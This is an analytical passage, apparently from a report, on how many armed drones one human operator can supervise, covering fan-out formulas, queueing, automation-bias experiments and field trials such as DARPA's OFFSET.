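At a fan-out of 16, the operator is always busy, and each drone takes up 6.25% of the operator's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit allows 11 drones instead of 16. With 60 seconds between requests, each drone takes up 25% of the operator's time, and the limit allows 2 drones instead of 4.

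The formula also assumes that the drones need attention at different times. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so requests that arrive together form a queue. If all 16 arrive at once, the last waits 300 seconds while the operator answers the other 15, and the average wait is 150 seconds. The Air Force's system for flying four Predators with one pilot had the same weakness.

The timing of requests will usually fall somewhere between perfect turn and all at once. Queueing theory has a standard model for this case, which engineers use for a mechanic who looks after several machines. Suppose that the time between a drone's requests averages 300 seconds, the time needed to answer one averages 20 seconds, and both follow an exponential distribution. The model then gives these results.

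| Drones | Time the operator is busy | Average wait in seconds | Drones working alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48% | 13 | 7.2 |
| 11 | 64% | 23 | 9.6 |
| 16 | 86% | 54 | 12.8 |
| 24 | 99% | 164 | 14.9 |

Increasing the number of drones from 16 to 24 triples the average wait but adds only two working drones. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same plateau, where adding robots stops improving the result because the user is overloaded.

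Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting into the fan-out formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Wait time (WT) includes the time a vehicle spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs attention. If requests in the example waited an average of 20 seconds, fan-out would fall from 16 to 8.5.

They measured these waits in a simulated attack on air defences. Twelve people each supervised four aircraft, using one of four versions of the planning software. Including the waits lowered the calculated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. Some people forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the aircraft circling. Others let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it.

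More help from software did not always shorten the waits. When one version highlighted busy periods in advance and recommended schedule changes, people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Waits still lowered capacity by 36% in the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

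Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. Waits measured with four aircraft also may not hold for 16. The corrected formula partly double-counts queueing, because while one aircraft waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula already includes that time as interaction time. This matters little here because queueing caused only a small part of the delay. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

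### One order for many aircraft

Fan-out assumes that every vehicle needs its own share of attention. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) places fan-out within a broader scheme called command complexity, based on how computer scientists describe the growth of an algorithm's work with the size of a problem.

If n robots work independently and each needs separate attention, the person's effort grows in proportion to n, written O(n). One of their examples is approving weapon releases one after another. If a single order, such as a search area drawn on a map, serves the whole group, the effort is constant, written O(1), however many robots there are. Effort grows faster than n if the person must coordinate robots that affect one another. When two robots push a box, for example, correcting one may require correcting the other.

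*A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with constant-effort control, which is meant to keep the player's work from growing with the number of vehicles. The player draws areas on a touchscreen that attract or repel simulated vehicles, and software on each vehicle works out where it should go. The same drawings worked for groups of 6, 12 and 24. However, each vehicle kept to its own altitude, so the software didn't have to prevent collisions, which it might have to do in a crowded attack.

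A commander can use group orders only if the aircraft in the swarm divide the work among themselves, for example by auction. The commander's effort rises again if he or she splits the swarm and directs each part separately. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found across three experiments that people need group orders to manage large teams, but that such orders make it harder to observe and direct individual members.

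A strike commander could approve 100 aimpoints by pressing one button, but the work of checking them grows with their number. If all 100 need approval within ten minutes, one person has six seconds for each. If each check takes 20 seconds, one person would need 33 minutes. Finishing within ten minutes would take four people, or five if none of them should be busy more than 70% of the time.

Checking only a sample is a poor substitute if errors are rare. Suppose five of the 100 aimpoints are wrong, and the commander spends the ten minutes checking ten at random for a minute each. There is a 58% chance that all ten are correct.

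The number of target checks depends on the number of aimpoints, not aircraft. Sending two drones to each aimpoint instead of one doubles the swarm without adding targets to check. A swarm that divides tasks by itself can therefore remove nearly all the work of steering and allocating aircraft without reducing the work of checking targets.

Giving the operator a veto instead of requiring approval doesn't solve this. If 16 requests arrive together and the drones attack after 30 seconds unless the operator stops them, an operator who needs 20 seconds per request can finish checking only one in time. The other 15 attacks would go ahead without a completed check unless the operator vetoed them blindly. Overload therefore leads to unchecked attacks when the human is on the loop, rather than the late attacks it causes when the human is in the loop.

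### Orders that come too early

In the fan-out formula, a vehicle's performance gets worse when the operator neglects it. A swarm's performance can improve at first, because its members need time to settle into an arrangement after an order. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues call this effect neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012).

Suppose that a commander waits t seconds before giving a new order, and the swarm then takes S(t) seconds to carry it out. The total time is

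T(t) = t + S(t).

Neglect benevolence means that some delay before giving an order shortens the total time to complete it. If the drones' response time S did not depend on the delay t, giving the order immediately would always be best. In an invented case, scattered drones need 120 seconds to form a new pattern if the order comes at once, but only 60 seconds if they first have 30 seconds to regroup, which cuts the total to 90. If the commander waits 60 seconds and the drones then need another 50, the total rises again to 110.

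Walker and colleagues found evidence of neglect benevolence when people directed a simulated swarm to search for targets over a delayed link. Operators used the effect in two ways, which worked equally well. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, which are mathematically simple, and gave a method for calculating the best moment to give an order. Jamming and losses would make a real attack much less orderly, so the proof doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a strike.

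It is hard to tell the best moment to give a swarm input just by watching it. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to approximate that moment, and can do better when a display shows the values the swarm's members are trying to agree on. A commander without such help might mistake a swarm that is still settling for one that has gone wrong, and delay it further with each correction. A slow link adds to the problem. Swarmer's operators in Ukraine can transmit only once a minute, so they could miss the best moment by up to a minute.

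Waiting for the swarm to settle before giving a new order makes sense only when the aim is to reach a new arrangement quickly. An order to call off an attack has to arrive before the weapons reach their target, whether or not the swarm has settled.

### What the formula leaves out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calculates the largest number of robots one person can supervise, but only under certain assumptions about the robots' independence. Drones in one attack, however, depend on each other. When an enemy shoots one down, its neighbours may take over its targets, and several could send the operator new requests at the same moment.

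Demand is also uneven. If each of 16 drones sends one request during an hour-long mission, the operator is busy for 320 seconds, or 9% of the hour. But if the drones arrive together and need answers within a minute, the operator can answer only three of them.

Averages also hide differences between tasks. Suppose that 15 requests take 10 seconds each and one takes 170 seconds because there may be civilians near the target. The average is still 20 seconds and the fan-out is still 16. But if the long request comes first, every other request waits nearly three minutes, which gives the operator a reason to rush the decision that most needs time.

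Interaction time probably also grows with group size. Olsen and Wood point out that it includes choosing which robot to help next and recalling what that robot was doing, and both take longer with more robots. In their tests with robots of different speeds, the calculated effort per interaction was higher when people had more of the bouncing robots active. If each drone after the first added one second to the 20 seconds per request, fan-out would fall from 16 to 11.

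The formula also makes no allowance for mistakes. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it leaves out false alarms. If each drone sent one false request halfway through its 300 seconds, and the operator needed 20 seconds to recognise it, fan-out would fall to 8.5.

Most of these corrections lower the number, but even a perfect estimate would measure only capacity, because the formula depends on how long a decision takes and not on whether it is right. An operator who approves every request after two seconds without examining the target has a fan-out of 151, while one who takes a minute has a fan-out of 6. Researchers could in principle define acceptable performance to include correct decisions, but in Olsen and Wood's mazes a robot counted as effective whenever it was moving.

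Questionnaires and body signals can measure an operator's workload, but they don't show whether the operator's approvals are right. To test judgment, researchers would have to mix wrong targets with valid ones and count how many of each the operator rejects as the number of aircraft increases.

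## Simulator experiments with operators of many aircraft

In a simulator, researchers know which targets are right, so they can count an operator's mistakes, which is rarely possible with combat reports. Most simulator experiments with operators of many aircraft have measured workload or speed instead. The few that counted mistakes suggest that people often accept wrong answers from a machine.

### Choosing a Tomahawk for a new target

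The Tomahawk missiles of 1991 could not change targets after launch. In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a version that a controller could redirect in flight, for example towards an air defence launcher that had just started transmitting. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. For each new target, someone would have to decide which missile to divert, based on its remaining fuel, its warhead and the importance of its original target.

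Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested how much a computer should help with that choice. The participants were 64 engineering students who had trained for 90 minutes and passed a quiz. Each student solved two problems on paper, choosing a missile from a table of those that could still reach the new target. In one problem, the table also had symbols showing how well a computer algorithm rated each missile for the target. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm did not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

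The students decided significantly faster with a recommendation, but not significantly more accurately. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. Their decision times did not differ measurably between the two cases, so a supervisor could not have noticed the problem from speed alone.

This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It makes human checks less useful, because they work best when the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, five of them wrong, and a person working without suggestions would fail to notice 10% of wrong targets. If the suggestions don't affect the person's judgment, an average of 0.5 wrong targets get through. If they raise the share missed to 60%, an average of three get through, even though a person still approves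 every attack.

The Tomahawk experiment is weaker evidence of this bias than it first appears. Students given a wrong recommendation also had extra intelligence to consider, so their problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain also report a statistical test meant for pairs of answers from the same people, although different students apparently received the right and wrong recommendations. They acknowledge that their result doesn't establish cause and effect.

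Comparing people with and without advice on the same problem is more informative. Cummings and Guerlain describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should present information and not tell the pilot what to do.

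Cummings and Guerlain chose a similar design for their next prototype, in which software would list the missiles that could reach a target but would not rank them. Software for a swarm could likewise show the operator the evidence about a vehicle without labelling it hostile. This would probably reduce automation bias, but the operator would lose some of the time that recommendations save.

### Consent and veto

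Cummings and Guerlain use a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. For the use of weapons, level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. Cummings and Guerlain warned of automation bias at both levels, because the person may judge the computer's choice without working through the alternatives. But their experiment only compared having a recommendation with having none, so it provides no evidence on whether requiring approval or allowing a veto is safer.

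Cummings and Mitchell included a veto in one version of their simulated attack on air defences. Waiting reduced capacity least in that version, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Like the fan-out formula, their capacity figures do not account for whether each decision was right.

A hypothetical case shows what a better experiment would need to count. Suppose 20 requests arrive, two of them for wrong targets, and the operator has time to check ten, chosen at random. The table gives the average results if the operator approves or vetoes only requests they have checked, and never rejects a valid target.

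| Arrangement | Valid targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked if checks are perfect | Wrong targets attacked if checks miss half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Veto | 18 | 1 | 1.5 |

Compared with requiring the operator's consent, giving the operator a veto doubles the number of valid targets attacked but always leads to more wrong attacks. Automation bias adds the same number of wrong attacks to both arrangements, so requiring consent does not eliminate its effect. The veto would look better in an experiment that counted only completed attacks, and consent would look better in one that counted only wrong attacks.

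### False reports from drones

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied what happens when drones explain their actions to the person supervising them. The drones were searching for people in an emergency, not attacking. A message might state that a drone was flying lower and more slowly because of mist.

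The researchers analysed answers from 78 paid online workers without drone experience, each of whom watched one recorded mission of about 90 seconds. Seven people with drone experience watched all five missions. The display tracked four drones, and in some missions a drone reported something that wasn't there. The online workers then answered questions about the mission and filled in a standard NASA workload questionnaire.

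| Events in the mission | False report | Median workload | Mission status perceived correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detected | Yes | 66.0 | 23% |
| Mist detected | No | 72.5 | 62.5% |
| Person and mist, short explanations | One of two | 86.0 | 39.5% |
| Person and mist, detailed explanations | One of two | 84.5 | 32% |
| Mechanical failure and change of route | No | 74.0 | 49% |

Workload was highest in two of the missions with simultaneous events. Simultaneous events can't fully explain this, because the last mission also had two at once and its median was only 74.0. The two most demanding missions also contained a false report and required viewers to switch between the map and the video.

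Participants understood the situation least well in the mission with the lowest workload. In that mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Most of the online workers noticed what the drone was doing, and 81% had looked at its video or wanted to, but on average they perceived only 23% of the situation correctly. A low workload score therefore does not guarantee that an operator understands what is happening.

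Experience didn't reliably prevent the error, as five of the seven experienced viewers also believed that the person was real. With so few people, the true rate among experienced viewers could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. Consistent with this, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

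When a person and mist appeared together, only about 20% of the online workers reported watching the video from both drones involved. With short explanations, 64% understood both events, compared with 48% with detailed ones. This is a difference of only two or three people, because each mission had about 16 online viewers.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't establish this, because every mission included the drones' explanations. It does show that people often believed false reports that came with explanations. Since the missions were recordings, participants couldn't question a drone, take control of it or approve anything.

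### More vehicles and more messages

After the paper test, researchers built a Tomahawk simulator with two screens, one for a map and one for choosing missiles and exchanging text messages. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports results from 42 Navy participants. While they monitored and redirected missiles, they received questions by message, such as how many missiles would hit their targets before a certain time. The researchers used reply time to measure workload and the accuracy of the answers to measure situation awareness, meaning how well a person knows what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

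Workload rose when participants had to redirect missiles, and performance fell with more missiles and more complex scenarios. A later estimate from the same research put the limit at about 12 vehicles per supervisor. Situation awareness did not change significantly with workload, but the messages used to measure it may have affected it.

Many participants answered messages before dealing with urgent requests to redirect a missile, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them that messages were the least important task. Those who kept replying for more than ten seconds after an urgent request tended to perform worse overall, with a correlation of −0.29 that accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory, and people who were already struggling may have preferred the easier task of answering messages. Still, a mission commander would also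 receive messages from headquarters and other units, so an experiment without messages probably makes supervision look easier than it would be.

Even a small increase in the number of vehicles can make an operator's job harder. When Nelson had people monitor three and then five simulated aircraft, they performed significantly worse and had a higher workload with five.

Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes an experiment closer to a strike. Twenty-two young men with video game experience used a simulated swarm to find, identify and neutralise vehicles. They had 20 minutes to neutralise 25 vehicles and two minutes to respond to each message. In one half of the session, vehicles and messages arrived more often. The participants wore heart monitors, a camera measured their pupils, and they rated their workload every 90 seconds.

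Pupil size responded to the heavier load, but variation in heart rate did not. Software trained on both signals could tell low from high mental effort with 83% accuracy in people whose data was not used in training. It recognised 96% of high-effort moments but only 55% of low-effort ones, so it would often have given false warnings of overload. Light also affects pupil size, so the researchers kept the lighting constant, which is much harder in a field trial.

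Monitoring an operator can be useful even if the warnings are imperfect. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, software tracked where people looked and predicted when they would fail to keep simulated aircraft out of danger. Alerting them at those moments halved the rate of damage. But their task was to avoid known hazards, which is easier to score than a judgment about whether a vehicle is hostile.

Rauffet's performance score has a similar limitation. It combined how quickly participants neutralised vehicles with whether they answered messages on time. It did not count attacks on the wrong vehicle, so a participant who rushed identification could have scored well.

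### When a swarm changes size

A swarm's size will change in combat, because the enemy may shoot some drones down and reinforcements may arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested whether a change in size affects the operator independently of the number of drones on the screen.

The participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone disappeared, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The first study had 16 participants and nine swarm sizes, from 4 to 20 drones, and the size either stayed the same between clips or changed by two. The second had 18 participants and five sizes, from 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16 between clips. Each participant saw about 100 clips in the first study and 75 in the second,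 or roughly 12 and 9 minutes of video.

The researchers compared clips that showed the same number of drones but followed clips with different numbers, to separate the effect of a change in number from the effect of the number itself. For example, a clip with ten drones could follow one with eight, ten or twelve.

| Change from the previous clip | Effect on accuracy | Effect on rated workload |
|---|---|---|
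| 2 drones | Little or none | Equal or lower after an increase, equal or higher after a decrease |
| 4 drones | No clear pattern | Similar, but weaker after a decrease |
| 8 drones | Worse after an increase, better after a decrease | No consistent effect |
| 12 drones | Similar to a change of 8 | None |

The swarm's previous size therefore seems to matter as well as its current one. Hunt and colleagues think small increases ease people into a larger swarm, while the strain of a larger swarm lingers after a small decrease. They suggest that a large change startles people enough to override both effects.

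A simpler explanation for the workload ratings is that people repeat their last answer until a large change makes them reconsider it. Someone who has just rated eight drones as a 3 may rate ten close to 3 as well, while someone coming down from twelve may stay close to the higher rating they gave twelve. The experiment can't distinguish this habit from lingering strain.

The evidence for the startling effect is also mixed. The researchers predicted that larger changes would move workload ratings further from the baseline, but the differences shrank. They treated this as support for a mental reset, a different idea from their original prediction. Participants described large increases as stressful, but their average surprise was only about 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper reports averages with standard errors but no significance tests, so the smaller differences could easily be due to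 chance.

For a strike, the fall in accuracy after large increases in the number of drones is probably the more important result. A commander who suddenly receives eight more drones may keep track of them less well than one who has had the same number all along. But software could automatically report when a drone disappears. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which their experiment did not test.

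### Measuring wrong approvals

The main studies differ in how close they come to measuring wrong approvals.

| Study | Participants | Vehicles | Wrong decisions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | 64 students | Missiles in a paper table | Wrong choice of missile |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 people | 4 aircraft | None in the capacity figures |
| Cummings | 42 Navy participants | Several missiles | Only as part of an overall score |
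| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | 78 online workers and 7 experienced people | 4 drones | Belief in false reports |
| Rauffet | 22 men with gaming experience | A swarm | None |
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 online participants | 4 to 24 drones | Wrong colour for a missing drone |

None of these experiments measured how often people approve wrong targets as the number of aircraft rises. The Tomahawk students were given the targets and could only choose the wrong missile. Viewers of the search missions could think they saw a person who wasn't there, but they had nothing to approve.

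Recent research on trust leaves the same gap. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision* (2026) examines how the kind of error an aid tends to make affects people's trust in it, but the task is avoiding collisions. Samotin (2026) uses a survey experiment to study whether militaries are prone to automation bias, and notes that evidence on how they interact with AI is limited. A survey can show which advice people say they would follow, but it can't reproduce a queue of requests with a deadline. Samotin also considers the opposite danger, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine too soon. In target approval, this would lead people to reject valid targets.

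These experiments may overstate or understate the error rates in real operations. Students and online workers lack military training and face no consequences for mistakes, so they may check less carefully than a real operator would. On the other hand, they face no danger, and their sessions are too short for the boredom and fatigue of a long watch. Trained people also accept wrong suggestions, so inexperience probably does not explain the whole problem.

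How often the machine is wrong also affects how people behave. Half of the Tomahawk students who received a recommendation got a wrong one, and three of the five search missions contained a false report. Someone who supervised a system this unreliable for a long time would probably learn to check it, but each student saw only one recommendation and each online worker only one mission. A real operator might check less after hundreds of correct suggestions.

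Rare errors are difficult to study because researchers need many errors to measure how well people catch them. If an operator correctly rejects 20 wrong targets in a row, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct rejections in a row. If the software were wrong once in 100 requests, an experiment would need about 30,000 requests to produce 300 errors, or 167 hours of work at 20 seconds per request.

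A more modest experiment would be practical. Thirty trained operators could each handle 200 requests, ten of them for wrong targets, in a little over an hour. Together they would judge 300 wrong targets, enough to tell an average error rate of 10% from one of 20% if individuals didn't differ too much. Repeating the test with different swarm sizes and deadlines would show whether people approve more wrong targets as the swarm grows.

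## Field trials of drone swarms under one operator

In a field trial, the operator supervises real drones, which can lose contact, run out of battery or crash. Since 2015, researchers, companies and armed forces have reported trials in which one or two people controlled from three to more than a hundred drones. Most of these reports come from the organisations that built or paid for the systems. The reported number of drones per operator also leaves out the people who launched, repaired or watched over them.

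### Early trials

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft together in 2015. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that a team of two controlled them, or 25 aircraft per person. The aircraft could not take off vertically, which limited how many the researchers could launch at once. In a later experiment, two such swarms fought a mock battle for control of the air.

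In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 Perdix drones, each small enough to hold in one hand, over a test range in California. The Pentagon announced the test in January 2017 and said the drones had made decisions collectively, flown in formation and adjusted when some dropped out. The announcement included no measurements of what the people in charge had to do, so the test is evidence only about the drones' software.

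In its CODE programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, came closer to testing one person's command of a strike. In trials in Arizona in 2018, one mission commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The aircraft shared out the work of finding and attacking targets behind simulated air defences. DARPA reported that when testers cut off communications and satellite navigation, the aircraft kept following the commander's last instructions. That would be useful under jamming, but nobody could have called off an attack while communications were down.

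The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme applied similar ideas to small guided bombs that exchanged information after release. People ranked the targets and set the rules before the flight. In the first test, in December 2020, an F-16 dropped two bombs, which jointly selected the two highest-ranked targets. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that an error in loading the software kept this decision from reaching the bombs' navigation systems, and both bombs instead hit a fallback location that planners had chosen in advance. Later tests used four and then six bombs.

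### One operator and about 100 robots

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme provides much better evidence about the operator. Two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, built swarms of small aircraft and ground robots and tested them in mock towns on US Army bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the Raytheon team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm, but all three had helped to develop the system.

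The robots had to find and secure a high-value target in the town. Printed tags, similar to barcodes, stood for enemies, bombs, civilians and intelligence. The robots read the tags with their cameras and "fought" some of them over Bluetooth. An enemy tag could disable a robot until it reached a medic tag or a person with a Bluetooth device walked through the launch area and revived it.

The operator wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan that divided the work into phases, and the operator started each phase with a single command. The operator could also order robots to search a building, surround it, go to a point, stop or return. For each order, the operator could name individual robots, name a group, or leave the choice to a central program called the dispatcher, which picked suitable robots nearby.

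In Scharre's terms this was central control, since one program assigned the tasks. Northrop Grumman's robots could bid for tasks instead, and at an earlier exercise they used a decentralised auction that worked even for robots out of contact with the operator. The Raytheon team called its operator the "swarm commander", but the job was narrower than a mission commander's because another team member decided which plans and orders to use.

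The "100" in the paper's title counts all the vehicles the operator deployed during the trial, including simulated ones. On 16 November the team had 91 real vehicles ready: 81 aircraft and 10 ground robots. The operator launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the operator deployed 103 different vehicles in all. The aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so the number in the air at any moment was far below 100. The team's largest swarm, two days later, had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, but two operators controlled it, dividing the town between them.

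Space on the ground also limited the swarm. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) calculates that the launch area at another base, a 170-metre stretch of road, could hold 240 vehicles packed closely together. With safe distances between them, only 130 would fit, which was 110 short of the team's goal.

### The people around the operator

Northrop Grumman's team reported an even higher ratio at Fort Campbell, 174 vehicles to one operator. Taranta and colleagues, who built that system, also list everyone who supported the operator, which reports of swarm trials rarely do.

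| Role | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | 1 | Set objectives and changed the plan |
| Swarm operator | 1 | Turned the plan into orders for the swarm |
| Health engineer | 1 | Watched the network and fixed faults in individual robots |
| Field operations officer | 1 | Ran launch, recovery, maintenance and safety |
| Field support | 8 or 9 | Prepared and recovered vehicles, and kept people safe |
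| Network engineer | 1 | Helped with the radio network |

That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 13 vehicles per person. This is still very low staffing compared with a Predator patrol, but the robots were small, carried no weapons and operated within a town about 300 metres across. Taranta and colleagues say each role carried as much responsibility as one person could handle without being overloaded. One operator's control of 174 vehicles therefore depended on at least two colleagues doing work that the operator would otherwise have had to do.

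Adams and colleagues do not say how many people were on the Raytheon team, but mention safety spotters, people who changed batteries, someone who ran the dispatcher, and a researcher who relayed messages to and from the operator. Shifts lasted 1 to 3.5 hours, while the team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site. Counting only the people present during a flight would leave out much of this work.

### How the researchers estimated workload

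Adams and colleagues estimated the operator's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used 30 seconds of this data at a time to estimate the operator's mental, physical, listening and speaking effort.

Visual effort was a problem because the operator couldn't wear an eye tracker with the headset. The researchers used an average value from an existing computer model of one person supervising one large drone. They then calculated

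workload = 100 × (measured effort + assumed effort) / 70.4,

where 70.4 is the maximum total effort in that model. They counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. The overload estimates made up 3.1% of the total, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2%, probably because it divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) In remarks published in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said the operators crossed the overload threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time.

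The 3.1% figure is quite sensitive to the estimate of visual effort. Supervising a hundred robots in virtual reality probably takes more visual effort than supervising one drone. The workload estimates averaged 46.6, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If accounting for the true visual effort added seven points to every estimate, and the estimates followed a bell curve, about 16% would be in the overload range.

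Other errors could have made the estimates too high. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software can count as physical effort. At 10:43 on 16 November it estimated the operator's physical workload at 63, although the operator was moving too little to explain this. The operators' own ratings averaged 33. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the readings they had. The estimates are therefore more useful for finding the hardest moments of a shift than for calculating exactly how often an operator was overloaded.

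### What the operators were doing when overloaded

The number of vehicles accounts for surprisingly little of the overload. The table shows five of the twelve shifts that have workload data and labels the two operators A and B.

| Shift in November 2021 | Operator | Vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14th | A | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
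| 16th | B | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | B | 30 to 125, real and simulated | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 | A and B | 140 real, later 50 simulated as well | 0%, measured for A only |

Operator A was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated vehicles in a hotel conference room than with about 90 real ones in the mock town. Part of this difference may come from the measurements, because the researchers had no speech data for the hotel session. But Operator B's shifts also suggest that faults and awkward orders mattered more than the size of the swarm.

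On 16 November, important visitors were watching and the team wanted to launch all the vehicles at once. Many vehicles blocked one another's routes. An operator would usually wait for the vehicles to clear the blockages on their own, but Operator B began giving them new orders within minutes. Workload peaked for the day at 10:07, when the operator was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck above the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been disabled. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range. The day's longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the operator worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

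The longest overload of the exercise came the next day, when hardly anything was flying. The radio network kept failing, and the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Operator B's workload stayed above the threshold for four minutes and 15 seconds while the operator tried to issue orders that the system wouldn't carry out. Less than half an hour later, with the software working, the same operator directed more than 100 simulated vehicles with a mostly normal workload.

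Real vehicles finally launched that afternoon in wind gusting up to 28 miles an hour, and drones of one older type began to fall from the sky. The display was not receiving the vehicles' positions. Team members asked Operator B to recall the drones, but the operator couldn't until the data returned. Workload rose again during this period.

After the exercise, both operators said that choosing vehicles one by one was hard work. Operator A felt "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher to choose them. The dispatcher did not distinguish between real and simulated vehicles, so the operator once had to select only simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew. The operator also described "flying blind" at another point, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

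This fits the theory that one person can command a large swarm only through group orders. It also means that an operator's workload can be comfortable for hours until the automation fails and the benefit of group orders is lost. In a strike, jamming and drone losses would probably cause such failures just when the commander had the most urgent decisions to make.

Adams and colleagues say the operators completed their missions, but the study measured workload, not the quality of decisions. It doesn't report how often a robot or an operator mistook a civilian tag for an enemy one. OFFSET is good evidence that one person with a support team can keep a swarm of this size busy, but it does not show whether that person could judge 100 attacks.

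### Three drones with live warheads

The best-documented recent test with real weapons was much smaller. At Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida, one operator used Auterion's Nemyx software to attack three targets with three small drones. Auterion ran the test with Kraken Kinetics, which supplied the warheads. Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc*, a Vietnamese news report based on Auterion's press release, says that the operator chose the targets and authorised the attack, while the software handled navigation, coordination and the final approach. Auterion says all three drones destroyed their targets.

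The Florida test, of which the Pentagon published a video, is better seen as the first well-publicised American example of a lethal attack by several drones under one person than as the first anywhere. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) describes it as probably the first documented attack of this kind, but Ukrainian crews had already attacked Russian troops using Swarmer's software, typically with three drones, as in Florida.

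With three drones and three targets, one person could have assigned the targets by hand in a few seconds. Since every drone reached its target, the test also did not show whether Nemyx can reassign the target of a drone that is shot down. A month earlier, Auterion had combined eight small attack drones and two larger fixed-wing drones from different manufacturers in one group, according to Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*. That was a harder test of coordination. The number of launch and safety staff is unclear in both cases.

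If the drones lose all contact with the operator, each one continues its task, according to Chip.pl. As in the CODE trials, this makes the attack harder to stop by jamming, but it also means the operator cannot call off an approved attack once the link fails.

### The Pentagon's Orchestrator competition

The Pentagon is now paying companies to develop software that would let one operator direct much more varied groups of uncrewed vehicles, including ones whose makers never designed them to work together. It launched a competition for this software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, on 13 January 2026, with up to $100 million in awards.

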